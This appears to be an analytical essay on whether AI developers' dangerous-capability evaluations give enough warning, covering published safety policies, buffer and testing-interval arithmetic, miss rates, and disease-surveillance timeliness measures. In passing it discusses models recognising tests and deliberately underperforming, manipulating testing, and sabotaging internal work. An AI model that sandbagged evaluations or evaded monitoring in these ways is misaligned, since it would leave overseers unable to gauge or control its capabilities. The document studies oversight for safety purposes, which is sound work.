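# Testing claims that dangerous-capability evaluations will give enough warning time

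## What AI developers promise about early warning, and how warning time is counted

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems on its own. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests partly to decide whether a finished model is fit for release. They also want early warning that their models are nearing a dangerous ability, because safeguards against misuse and theft take time to build.

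AI developers' published safety policies each name capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the developer says it will need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy. GovAI says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that AI laws in California, New York and the European Union are partly based on these policies.

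### What a test looks like

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes questions that specialists wrote about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea through acquiring materials to release. Some concern how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong, which a novice would normally have to learn from an experienced colleague. OpenAI's testers put the questions to a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and they give it the best supporting software they have, since a determined attacker would do the same. Getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools or further training, is called elicitation. Better elicitation methods may be found later, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

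OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which a model may have reached the capability threshold. Staff compile the results for an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can accept them, ask for slower and more expensive evidence such as laboratory studies, or recommend safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

Developers run most of these tests themselves, sometimes with outside specialists. They may test versions saved during training, the finished model before release, and later versions after a large update. In any of these tests, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can always make a strong case against sabotage by its own models, partly because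 the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

### The promises and their revisions

Google DeepMind's 2024 promise is the most specific. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that the company would run its early warning tests "frequently enough that we have notice before that threshold is reached". The full document, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, said the company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Effective compute is a single measure of training effort that combines computing power, data and better algorithms. The company would design the tests so that it was "confident" a model would pass them before coming within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months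 of fine-tuning, of a "critical capability level", its name for a capability threshold.

The alert threshold is the test result that sets off the alarm, and the safety buffer is the distance in capability between it and the capability threshold. A model that has not reached the alert threshold must still be more than 6x away from the capability threshold. The next test comes after at most a 6x increase, so the model cannot reach the capability threshold before then. How many months a 6x increase takes depends on how fast the company is scaling up.

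All this holds only if the company has set the alarm correctly, and nobody can confirm that until a model reaches the critical level. Google DeepMind also planned to write its response after the alarm, once it had analysed the results. If the safeguards were not ready, it would pause deployment or development, or add measures such as more precise tests.

Google DeepMind dropped both numbers in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) and instead said it intended to test "regularly". It kept the early warning tests and the idea of a safety buffer, introduced the term "alert threshold", and reserved the right to test more often or move that threshold if progress sped up. It also weakened its commitment to a hold, saying that a response plan "may involve" one.

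Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published seven months later in September, tied assessments to events instead of a fixed schedule. The company would assess a new model for its first external release, and assess later versions if they showed meaningful new abilities or a material gain in performance. For models that can speed up AI research, the framework allowed the company to base the alert threshold on its own observed progress instead of test scores.

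Version 3.1, of April 2026, keeps that schedule. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, and an alert as a sign that a model may reach a critical level "in the foreseeable future". The alert threshold can now include expert judgement alongside test results. If a model reaches the threshold but the company judges that it is still distant from the critical level, the company may move the threshold. The company also says it may wait until a model reaches the level that calls for safeguards before choosing specific ones, because it cannot always anticipate what will suit models beyond the current frontier. This last point may matter most for warning time, since a company can hardly know how long safeguards will take to put in place before it has chosen them.

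The same version adds "tracked capability levels". An update in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presents these as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. They are easy to confuse with alert thresholds, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of GovAI's staff, explains that an alert threshold indicates that a model may be approaching a critical level, while a tracked level marks a smaller danger in its own right. In biology, the smaller danger would probably arrive first and so give some notice of the larger one, but Google DeepMind does not say how far apart the two are.

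Anthropic has changed its policy in a similar way and explained its reasons more fully. Its 2023 policy also had a 6x buffer, and called for tests at every 4x increase in effective compute or every three months. According to GovAI, the company also committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the 4x step but extended the three months to six. According to the change log in its current policy, Anthropic had found that the shorter interval led its teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. It dropped the fixed buffer because the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". That uncertainty also means Anthropic cannot say how much warning a buffer gives.

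Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In version 3.4, effective July 2026, Anthropic states that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail on what evaluations will determine" whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks for a strong overall argument about safety and publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it will publish an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The 30 days start at that determination, so they exclude the time the company took to notice the risks. The threshold for AI that automates AI research, which Anthropic concedes has been hard to pin down, does include some foresight, because the company counts a doubling in the pace of progress that it expects as well as one that it observes. Anthropic adds that earlier or more easily measured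 thresholds "may be sensible" for this capability.

OpenAI wrote about time most openly at the start, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The company said that many safeguards "require adequate lead time to implement" and that it would forecast risks for that reason. It planned to test as often as needed, including at every increase of more than 2x in effective compute. In one imagined scenario, staff discover a much better prompting technique, recalculate, and project that a model now in training will reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity within six months. Because of that forecast, the company stops developing the model until the safeguards suffice.

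Version 2, of April 2025, has no 2x trigger. OpenAI commits to testing every covered model before deployment and to starting work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", but it does not specify how likely or how far in advance. Its indicative thresholds signal that a model may already have reached the capability threshold, so they serve more to detect a crossing than to warn of one in advance. The sequence of capability levels does give some advance notice. For AI that improves AI, OpenAI says it must have made significant progress by the "High" level on the safety work that the "Critical" level will require.

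OpenAI (2026) called this framework "the foundation" of its approach when it issued a companion document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. In that document, the company refers to "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size.

These revisions have a fair defence. OpenAI points out that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before, and a testing schedule tied to training compute would miss such a jump. Testing at each release, or after each substantial gain, may well catch more. But the revisions also make the promise harder for anyone outside the company to check. An auditor with access to the compute records and test scores could have detected a breach of Google DeepMind's 2024 commitment, whereas "regularly" and "marginally earlier" are so vague that very little would clearly count as a breach.

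### The chain of dates

People who speak of "six months' warning" may be counting from quite different starting points. Six dates matter:

1. A model acquires the ability that the alert threshold describes.
2. Testers run the test.
3. Someone reads the result.
4. The company declares an alert, and the alert reaches a person who can act on it.
5. The safeguards work.
6. Someone can use the dangerous ability to do harm.

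Nothing guarantees that the fifth date comes before the sixth, and the whole subject turns on whether it does.

Detection lag is the time from a model crossing a threshold to someone noticing, here the first date to the third. Lead time runs from the alert reaching someone who can act to the moment the danger is real, the fourth date to the sixth. Response time is what the company needs, once the alert has arrived, to put the protective action in place: the fourth date to the fifth. Then

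usable warning = lead time − response time.

If the result is negative, the warning came too late. Both terms on the right are measured from the alert, so its date cancels out, and usable warning is the time from when the safeguards work to when the dangerous capability becomes usable. An early alert helps only if it makes the safeguards arrive earlier. For example, a company that raises the alarm in January but starts work on safeguards in June gains nothing from the months between.

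In an invented example, a developer has set an alert threshold for help with biological weapons. It plans to respond by tightening security around the model's weights, the files that anyone would need to copy to run the model. The added security takes six months to install.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A model in training reaches the alert threshold; nobody knows |
| 3 | The testing team runs its scheduled evaluation |
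| 4 | Biologists finish grading the answers, and the team reads the result |
| 5 | The safety committee declares an alert |
| 10 | The next model has the full dangerous ability, and a thief who copied it could use it |
| 11 | The tighter security is in place |

The developer could truthfully announce that its tests picked up the signal in a model that existed ten months before the danger. This is back-dating, which means counting a signal from the day the sample was taken or the model was built, when nobody yet knew the result. The figure is seven months if counted from the test, and five if counted from the alert, which is the proper lead time. The response needs six months, so usable warning is minus one month, and the weights are exposed for that month. Faster review would have been enough to fix this, even with the same test. If the biologists and the committee had done their work in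 the same month as the test, the alert would have come in month 3 and the security would have been in place in month 9, one month before the danger.

In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that tests of Astra, an unreleased model, had shown large advances "over the past few days", and that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. The results, decision and public notice therefore came within days of one another. OpenAI was already monitoring Astra's uses as an agent but was still introducing stricter security controls, and it paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet them. It gave no date for when Astra had first acquired the ability, so outsiders cannot work out the detection lag. If Astra was at the Critical level, lead time measured to that level was zero or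 less, although OpenAI had already rated earlier models High, one level below.

One objection is that a developer, unlike someone facing an earthquake, can delay the danger by pausing. Every month a model is held back adds a month of warning, so a late alert would only cost the developer money. This objection is strong when the danger begins with release, as with a chatbot that would coach amateurs. It is much weaker when harm can begin inside the company, through theft of the weights or a model that sabotages the work it is helping with. One developer's pause also can't delay a rival's model. Anthropic now gives this as a reason for not promising to follow its industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if the careful developer stops, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

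So the end date of the warning period needs as much care as the start date. In Google DeepMind's 2024 promise, the period ended when a model reached the critical level, whether or not anyone could misuse it. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model at the High level, and during development of a model at the Critical level. Counting to the date when an outsider can use an ability, rather than the date when a model first has it, can add months of apparent warning even though the events are the same.

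### What a checkable claim must state

The claim "Our evaluations will give us enough warning" is too vague to test as it stands. To test it, we need a definition of the danger narrow enough that two people would agree on whether a model has reached it, and we need to know which two dates the warning time is counted between. It is also better to define the danger as a capability than as a disaster. If an alert leads to good safeguards and no attack follows, a scorer who looks only for attacks will count the alert as a false alarm.

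A claim must also state how often a danger arrives without an alert (a miss) and how often an alert occurs without a danger (a false alarm). It must give both rates because either error is easy to eliminate by allowing more of the other. For example, a detector that goes off for every new model never misses. OpenAI deliberately leans towards false alarms, and has treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. That is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but if every strong model triggers an alert, the alerts carry little information about how close the danger is. Google DeepMind can move an alert threshold after a model reaches it. It may have good reason to do so, since a test can turn out to have been too easy, but unless it keeps the old threshold on record, the false alarm won't be counted.

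Finally, the claim must include how long the response takes. Five months of lead time is plenty to switch on an existing filter, but too short for a security programme that takes a year.

A claim in the proper form might read as follows (the figures are invented): "An alert will reach the safety committee at least six months before any of our models meets the written threshold for helping novices make known biological weapons. This will hold for at least nine in ten crossings. At least two in three alerts will be followed by a crossing within a year. The safeguards will be working within four months of the alert." If the company fixes this wording before the outcome is known and someone scores the claim afterwards, this is a prospective test that the company can fail.

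Google DeepMind's 2024 version met part of this standard. It named the dangers and the end point and gave a distance, but it described its reliability only as "confident" and gave no false-alarm rate or response time. The newest versions from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and OpenAI's version 2, name their dangers in some detail but don't give a minimum warning time or the share of crossings the company expects to catch.

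Other fields have had to put similar assurances into a form that people can score. Intelligence agencies, disease surveillance networks and earthquake warning systems all promise to warn people of danger in time to act, and outsiders have checked those promises and sometimes found that they fell short. Their methods are useful here, but these fields can score their warnings against many past attacks, outbreaks and earthquakes, while AI has had only a few threshold crossings.

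## Calculating how much warning a testing schedule can give

If a developer publishes the size of its safety buffer and the spacing of its tests, anyone with an estimate of how fast AI is progressing can calculate how much warning the plan would give if every test worked perfectly, without access to the company. Real tests give less warning than that, so if the result is shorter than the warning the developer promised, the plan cannot meet the promise.

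### Turning a buffer into months

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) points out that developers need a buffer because they can't run evaluations constantly. It says the buffer can be set as an amount of effective compute or as "simply some n-months in human time". Months are easier to plan around, but the 6x buffers of 2023 and 2024 were in effective compute, and converting them to months requires knowing how fast effective compute grows.

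Anthropic supplies a handy one in a footnote to its current policy. If computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 9x. Anthropic offers this as an illustration, not as a measurement of its own progress. Growth compounds, so the time needed for a 6x increase is a ratio of logarithms:

ln 6 / ln 9 = 1.792 / 2.197 = 0.82 years, or 9.8 months.

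If testing and deciding took no time, Google DeepMind's 2024 buffer would have given up to 9.8 months of lead time, but only if a test fell on the day a model reached the alert threshold. The company planned to test at every 6x increase, which is also the size of the buffer. A model that falls just short of the alert threshold at one test will therefore have crossed the whole buffer and reached the critical level by the next test, so the guaranteed lead time is zero. If a model is equally likely to reach the alert threshold at any point between two tests, the average lead time is half the interval, or 4.9 months.

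The same reasoning works for any schedule. Call the buffer B, the spacing between tests S and the yearly growth g. In years,

guaranteed lead time = ln(B/S) / ln g

average lead time = (ln B − ½ ln S) / ln g.

The table applies these formulas to a 6x buffer. The last two columns use growth of 81x a year. Anthropic describes this in its footnote as double the rate of progress, because it equals two years of 9x growth in one year.

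| Tests at every | Guaranteed, 9x a year | Average, 9x a year | Guaranteed, 81x a year | Average, 81x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | 0 months | 4.9 months | 0 months | 2.4 months |
| 4x | 2.2 months | 6.0 months | 1.1 months | 3.0 months |
| 2x | 6.0 months | 7.9 months | 3.0 months | 3.9 months |

The first row is Google DeepMind's 2024 plan and the second is Anthropic's 2023 plan. OpenAI's 2023 plan was to test at every 2x, but it gave no buffer, so the third row is hypothetical. The faster columns matter because METR has since estimated that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed.

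Google DeepMind's framework also called for a test after every three months of fine-tuning. If the company fine-tuned its models all year round, the gap between tests would never exceed three months, and 6.8 of the 9.8 months would be guaranteed. But fine-tuning can itself bring out a dangerous ability, and for that case the framework set a buffer of three months, again the same as the interval between tests. The guaranteed warning is then zero, and the average is six weeks.

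A second complication reduces the company's warning time. The calculations assume that effective compute grows smoothly, which is reasonable for an industry over several years but not for a single training run. A model that trains for 120 days at a steady rate has used a sixth of its compute by day 20, so the final 6x increase takes only 100 days. If the model reaches the critical level before the run ends, it crosses the buffer even faster. Testing saved versions during the run can catch this, provided that someone reads the results within weeks.

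Nobody outside Google DeepMind can repeat this calculation for its later frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' policies, gave the company 10% for evaluation frequency. The reviewers found no description of the safety buffer or of what determines how often the tests run. They also objected to making tests depend on a noticeable gain in ability, because by the time anyone notices the gain, it may be too large for safeguards to catch up.

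Anthropic's current policy has no fixed buffer either, but we can still calculate how out of date the public information may become. Its risk reports come out every three to six months, and each may describe the company's models as they were 30 days before publication. Just before a new report appears, the public information may therefore be seven months old. In seven months, effective compute grows 3.6x at the slower rate and 13x at the faster one, and the 13x figure is more than twice the old buffer. Anthropic's extra analyses, which the release of a significantly more capable model also triggers, can update the information sooner.

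### Subtracting the time for testing, deciding and responding

The invented developer in the previous section took two months to get from a test to an alert and another six to respond. With tests at every 6x and growth of 9x a year, the average of 4.9 months leaves a lead time of 2.9 months and a usable warning of minus 3.1 months. The developer has time to spare only if its timing is lucky, and even the full 9.8 months leaves just 1.8. At 81x a year, even the luckiest developer is 3.1 months late. When usable warning is negative, the shortfall is how long the developer would have to hold the model back.

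The same calculation can also give the buffer needed for a chosen warning time. To guarantee the eight months that this developer needs, with tests at every 6x, the buffer would have to be 26x at the slower rate of growth and 112x at the faster one. With tests at every 2x, it would fall to about 9x and 37x. Testing more often is clearly a less burdensome way to guarantee the warning time than widening the buffer. A very wide buffer would also trigger alarms over models that are nowhere near dangerous.

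Developers could save time by testing faster, and some seem to be doing so. Testers have had days instead of weeks to study some models before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Outside researchers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on its use, so they can't run large or thorough tests in the time they have. Hurried testing shortens the delay by a few weeks but is more likely to miss something.

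A weak test also uses up some of the buffer. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a 2024 post, recommends a buffer to cover the possibility that testers have failed to draw out a model's full ability, and sometimes also to give months of warning. Any part of the buffer that makes up for weak elicitation can't also provide warning time. Suppose weak elicitation makes a model appear to have a third of its real effective compute. The model then reaches the alert threshold when it is 2x from the danger instead of 6x. With tests still 6x apart and growth of 9x a year, the alert comes about a month after the danger on average, and six months after at the latest.

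This error may grow with newer models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that tests with a fixed computing budget can systematically underestimate AI agents' capabilities. Newer models gain more from a larger budget, and a fixed budget cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. So a correction that a developer measured on last year's model may be too small for this year's.

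### The chance that the tests miss the crossing

The arithmetic so far assumes that a test always goes off once a model has passed the alert threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, worked out what happens when it may not. They build up their formula in four steps:

1. They place every danger on a single scale of severity, y, and assume that each test looks for one level on it. An AI model's true level, which nobody observes directly, is yₜ.
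2. They give the tests at each level a sensitivity, r(y). In a thin slice of the scale with width du, the tests detect the danger with probability r(u)du.
3. Tests for levels above yₜ always come back negative, so there are no false alarms.
4. The estimate of how dangerous the model is, ŷ, is the highest level that any test detected.

For the estimate to be no higher than some level ŷ, every test between ŷ and the model's true level must have missed. Multiplying together the chances of a miss in all those thin slices gives

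F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ up to yₜ.

F(ŷ) is the probability that the estimate is ŷ or lower. The integral adds up the sensitivity over the part of the scale that the model has already covered. Each increase of 1 in the integral cuts the chance of a miss to 37% of what it was.

In their example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the danger threshold is at 5, and AI models advance one level per time step. One developer's tests have a sensitivity of 2 at every level, and another's have a sensitivity of 0.5. On average, the first developer notices the crossing half a step late and the second about 1.5 steps late. By the time models reach level 10, five levels past the threshold, the chance that the second developer still hasn't noticed is exp(−0.5 × 5), or 8%. Even poor tests therefore do fairly well if the developer keeps running them across the whole range.

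Bova and colleagues also model developers running out of money for hard tests by letting the sensitivity drop to 0.1 above level 6. This leaves only one well-tested level beyond the threshold, and the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 10% for the stronger tests and 40% for the weaker ones. If the threshold itself lies beyond the well-tested range, both developers miss more than 80% of crossings.

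The weaker developer's average lag falls from about 1.5 steps to 1.27 when it tests less often, because the average includes only the crossings that the tests caught, and many of those it used to catch late are now missed. A company could therefore truthfully report that it now notices crossings faster while its testing gets worse, so average lag means little unless the share of missed crossings is reported with it.

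Bova and colleagues also simulated how competition could produce such a gap. In their scenario, developers pay for good tests early on, then cut back as the pressure to release grows. The tests track the danger well at first, but their sensitivity drops sharply just past the threshold. An outsider who judged the tests by their earlier record would therefore trust them just as they became less reliable.

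These results show how late an alarm comes after the crossing, but developers promised lead time before it. Bova and colleagues don't calculate lead time, but their formula can give it if the developer sets an alert threshold below the danger. If the alert is set at level 3 and the danger is at level 5, the chance of an alert before the danger is 1 − exp(−2 × 2), or 98%, with the stronger tests and 63% with the weaker ones. The chance of at least one full level of warning is 86% with the stronger tests and 39% with the weaker ones.

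The weakest assumption, in my reading of the derivation, would be hidden in the multiplication, so it deserves a closer look.

 

Multiplying the tests' chances of a miss is valid only if the misses are independent. In practice, a single cause could make many tests miss at once. Poor elicitation would lower every score, and so would a model that recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. In such cases, extra tests add much less protection than the formula implies.

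The single scale is another simplification, since a model might be good at planning an attack and poor at fixing a failed laboratory procedure. The sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 are also invented. Bova and colleagues could not readily infer real sensitivities from published tests by METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI models. An outsider can use the formula to see which gaps in testing would matter most, but can't yet use it to estimate any real company's miss rate.

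### The trade between false alarms and delay

Bova and colleagues leave out false alarms to keep the mathematics manageable. Statisticians have studied false alarms since the 1950s in a field called quickest detection, which grew out of quality control in factories. An inspector takes noisy measurements of a process that changes at some unknown moment. The inspector wants to notice the change quickly without stopping the production line over a false alarm.

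The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. Bourazas (2026) explains it in *Statistical Process Control*, a lecture course at the University of the Aegean. After each measurement, the inspector takes the amount by which it exceeds the normal average, subtracts a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the inspector resets it to zero. While nothing has changed, the allowance pulls the total down. After a lasting rise, the total climbs until it passes a limit and triggers an alarm. In one of Bourazas's examples, the process shifts slightly after the tenth measurement. No single measurement is unusual enough to raise an alarm, but the running total passes its limit at the thirteenth.

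A higher limit means fewer false alarms and a longer wait. The mathematician Gary Lorden worked out the terms of this trade in 1971. No method is the fastest for every possible moment of change, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of his work, explains, so he compared methods by their worst-case average delay. He proved that there is a floor on this delay and that CUSUM comes ever closer to it as false alarms become rarer. Earthquake warning has a physical floor of its own, but this one comes from the noise in the data. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give the approximate formula:

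delay ≈ ln(T) / D.

T is the average number of tests between false alarms, and D is the average evidence each test provides after the change. If the change raises scores by δ standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary by chance), then D = δ²/2. The alarm can't go off until ln(T) units of evidence have built up, which takes about ln(T)/D tests.

Suppose a developer runs an automated test every week, and crossing the alert threshold raises the score by one standard deviation, so D is 0.5. The table compares the formula's results with more exact figures from the software company SAS. The last column keeps the same alarm settings but assumes the crossing raises the score by only half a standard deviation.

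| Average time between false alarms | Delay by the formula | More exact delay | More exact delay, half the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 weeks | 7.3 weeks | 4.5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 335 weeks (6.4 years) | 11.6 weeks | 8.4 weeks | 27 weeks |
| 931 weeks (18 years) | 13.7 weeks | 10.4 weeks | 38 weeks |

The formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare. Here it overstates the delay by about three weeks, though it gets the rate of increase roughly right. With the stronger signal, going from a false alarm every nine months to one every 18 years adds only six weeks to the delay. Halving the signal has a much larger effect, tripling the delay at the middle setting. Retuning the alarm for the smaller change helps somewhat, but with a false alarm every 737 weeks, detection still takes 29 weeks. Most developers would therefore gain more warning from a test with a stronger signal than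 from an alarm that goes off more easily.

This delay uses up part of the buffer. If the developer tests monthly instead of weekly, the middle setting takes 8.4 months to raise the alarm, which leaves only 1.4 months of a 9.8-month buffer. A developer that tests only at every 4x or 6x increase can't wait for evidence to build up over several rounds, so each round needs many questions and little noise to be decisive by itself.

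Real test scores also don't fit the assumptions behind these figures. The calculations treat each result as independent, but successive versions of one AI model are likely to share strengths and quirks. Bourazas shows that when neighbouring results have a correlation of 0.5, an alarm designed to go off falsely once in 200 tests does so once in 38. The theory also assumes that scores settle at a new level after the change, whereas AI models keep improving. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to monitor language models that allows for this continuing drift. It also warns that a detected change may invalidate the earlier calibration, so the developer may have to recalibrate its tests at the time it most needs to rely on them.

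Researchers have begun to compare AI monitors with Lorden's floor, though on a much smaller scale than that of dangerous capabilities. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measures how many tokens, the word fragments a language model produces one at a time, pass before a monitor detects that the model has started making things up. With a false alarm every 100 tokens and 3.5 units of evidence per token, the floor is ln 100 / 3.5, or 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. Counting the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Much of the gap between the detectors and the floor arose because the detector's score captured less than a quarter of the evidence available in the data.

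A detector can also recognise failures reliably but too late to give warning. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), a simple rule based on the cap on response length caught every failure of the language model Apertus, with almost no false alarms. None of its alarms was early, and the paper lists its lead figure as 3,276 tokens late. A dangerous-capability evaluation with a high accuracy score could have the same problem if testers measured its accuracy on models already well past the threshold.

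### What a calculation can refute

The calculation is most useful when it shows that a developer's schedule cannot give enough warning. If the gap between tests is as large as the buffer, even perfect tests cannot guarantee any lead time. If a company with that schedule promised that it would always have six months to improve its security, an outsider could reject the promise without seeing any test results. The company could respond by testing more often, widening the buffer or committing to a pause, and anyone could then redo the calculation.

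A good result proves much less, because the calculation assumes that a 6x gap in effective compute is also a substantial gap in dangerous capability. Effective compute measures what goes into a model. If ability in some field rises slowly for years and then shoots up, nearly all of the change may come in the last 6x before the threshold, and a test at the start of that range would find almost nothing. METR (2024) recommended that tests report a continuous, evenly spaced measure of dangerous capability, partly so that developers could state their buffers on that scale.

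The threshold may also be unclear. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a model that "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause severe harm with a biological weapon. Somebody has to decide how much help is meaningful and which weapons count. Testers also can't always run the whole dangerous task, because doing so may be unethical or too expensive, so they use substitute tasks and infer how the model would do on the real one.

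*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises on which safety arguments often rest. One is that a model which doesn't show an ability in testing probably can't use it to cause harm. The other is that evaluators will see precursors of a dangerous ability before the ability itself appears. Both are claims about how AI models behave, so arithmetic on a testing schedule can't confirm them. The arithmetic would also give an average of 4.9 months' warning if the test were a general-knowledge quiz, held at every 6x with a 6x buffer.

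## Reconstructed timelines: how disease surveillance measures its head start

A calculation can show that a testing schedule is too slow, but judging how a real warning system performs requires evidence from past events. Public health researchers have long done this by going back over an outbreak, dating each milestone, such as the first case, the detection, the report to the authorities and the response, and measuring the time between them.

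The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) expects evaluators to measure these gaps. Its 2001 guidelines for evaluating surveillance systems list nine attributes, including timeliness, which is how quickly one step follows another. Two others are sensitivity, the share of real cases or outbreaks that a system catches, and predictive value positive, the share of its reports that turn out to be real. An evaluator who follows the guidelines therefore checks a system's misses and false alarms as well as its speed.

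### From the first case to the public announcement

Chan, Brewer and colleagues (2010), in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, applied the method to outbreak reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) published from 1996 to 2009. In the 281 outbreaks that met their criteria, the median time from the estimated start was 23 days to discovery and 32 days to the first public communication. Discovery became about 7.3% faster each year and communication 6.2% faster. One of the researchers later reported the raw figures for discovery in a comment on MDedge's *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge*, with the median time falling from 30 days in 1996 to 14 in 2008.

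*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) extended the record by five years and listed the events that can date each milestone. It dates an outbreak's start to the earliest recorded symptom or medical visit, and its discovery to the earliest of a dozen kinds of event, including a laboratory confirmation, a statement by a local official and a post on ProMED, an electronic network for outbreak reports. A medical visit is on both lists, so a single visit could supply both dates and make the delay zero if nobody recorded when symptoms began. Kluberg and colleagues nevertheless think their estimated dates probably overstate the delays overall.

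The measured delay depends heavily on the choice of end point. Across 1996–2014, the median was 20 days to discovery, 32 to public communication, 36 to laboratory confirmation and 49 to WHO's own report. An agency that wanted to look fast could truthfully quote the 20 days, although the median for public communication was 12 days longer.

Kluberg and colleagues also tested whether detection sped up after revised international health regulations took effect in June 2007. After that date, an undiscovered outbreak was 84% more likely to be discovered on any given day than before. But when the researchers split the data at other years, the difference was largest at 2005, two years before the regulations applied. Detection was already getting faster, so the regulations can't explain all of the improvement. The same check would be useful if an AI developer said that a new testing policy had shortened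 its detection lag.

### The 7-1-7 target

In 2021, Tom Frieden, a former director of the CDC, and his colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target. Under this target, a health system should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within 1 day of detection, and complete the early response within 7 days of notification.

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) defines emergence, for a disease that is new to an area, as the day the first linked patient had symptoms. For a disease that is always present, emergence is the day cases rose a set amount above normal. Detection is the day anyone first recorded the event in any system, even if nobody in charge saw the record, so the notification date is the better guide to when a response could have begun. The response is complete only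 when the last applicable item is done on a list of seven, which includes investigating, confirming the cause in a laboratory and starting countermeasures.

Officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda reviewed 41 events for the study. The median times nearly met the targets, at 6 days to detect, 0 to notify and 8 to respond, but only 11 of the 41 events met all three targets, because different events failed at different steps. Officials took a first action within a day of notification in 80% of events, but they completed the whole list of response actions within a week in only 49%. An AI developer could likewise start work on a safeguard long before it provides any protection.

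Two newer evaluations of national systems cover January 2024 to June 2025. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026) evaluates Liberia's system, and *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) evaluates Thailand's.

| Evaluation | Events | Detected in 7 days | Notified in 1 day | Responded in 7 days | Met all three |
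|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bochner and colleagues, five countries | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Jetoh and colleagues, Liberia | 134 | 71% | 98% | 59% | 43% |
| Watakulsin and colleagues, Thailand | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

The figures in the table are not comparable enough to rank countries or show progress over time. The countries in the 2023 study chose which events to review and assessed themselves. In Liberia, 61% of the events were mpox. Thailand's 50% means that 410 events met the target out of the 827 for which staff could find every date. The true share for all 1,435 events is between 29%, if no event with a missing date met the target, and 71%, if every one did.

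Outbreak records often lack dates, and the gaps may not be random. In *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020), only 184 of 296 outbreaks had the dates needed to calculate the time to detection. Central Africa had the slowest median detection, at 16 days, and also the smallest share of outbreaks with usable dates, at 52%. If outbreaks with poor records also tend to be detected more slowly, the published medians understate the typical delay.

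7-1-7 also has no date for when an outbreak becomes too large to contain, so it measures detection lag and response time but can't show whether the response came soon enough. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* reconstructs the timeline of the 2009 flu pandemic. If laboratories had tested samples from California more urgently, the global alert might have come about a week earlier, on 18 April. But the virus had already spread throughout Mexico and the United States by then, so the extra week would probably not have contained it. The researcher who commented for MDedge conceded that there was still no evidence that faster detection leads to better outcomes, though the idea is intuitive.

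### How much warning did sewage give of COVID-19?

People infected with the COVID-19 virus shed it in their stool, some before they feel ill. In 2020, researchers began measuring the virus in sewage, hoping to detect outbreaks before clinics did. *Making waves* (Bibby, Bivins and colleagues, 2021) reports that their published lead times ranged from 0–2 days to three weeks.

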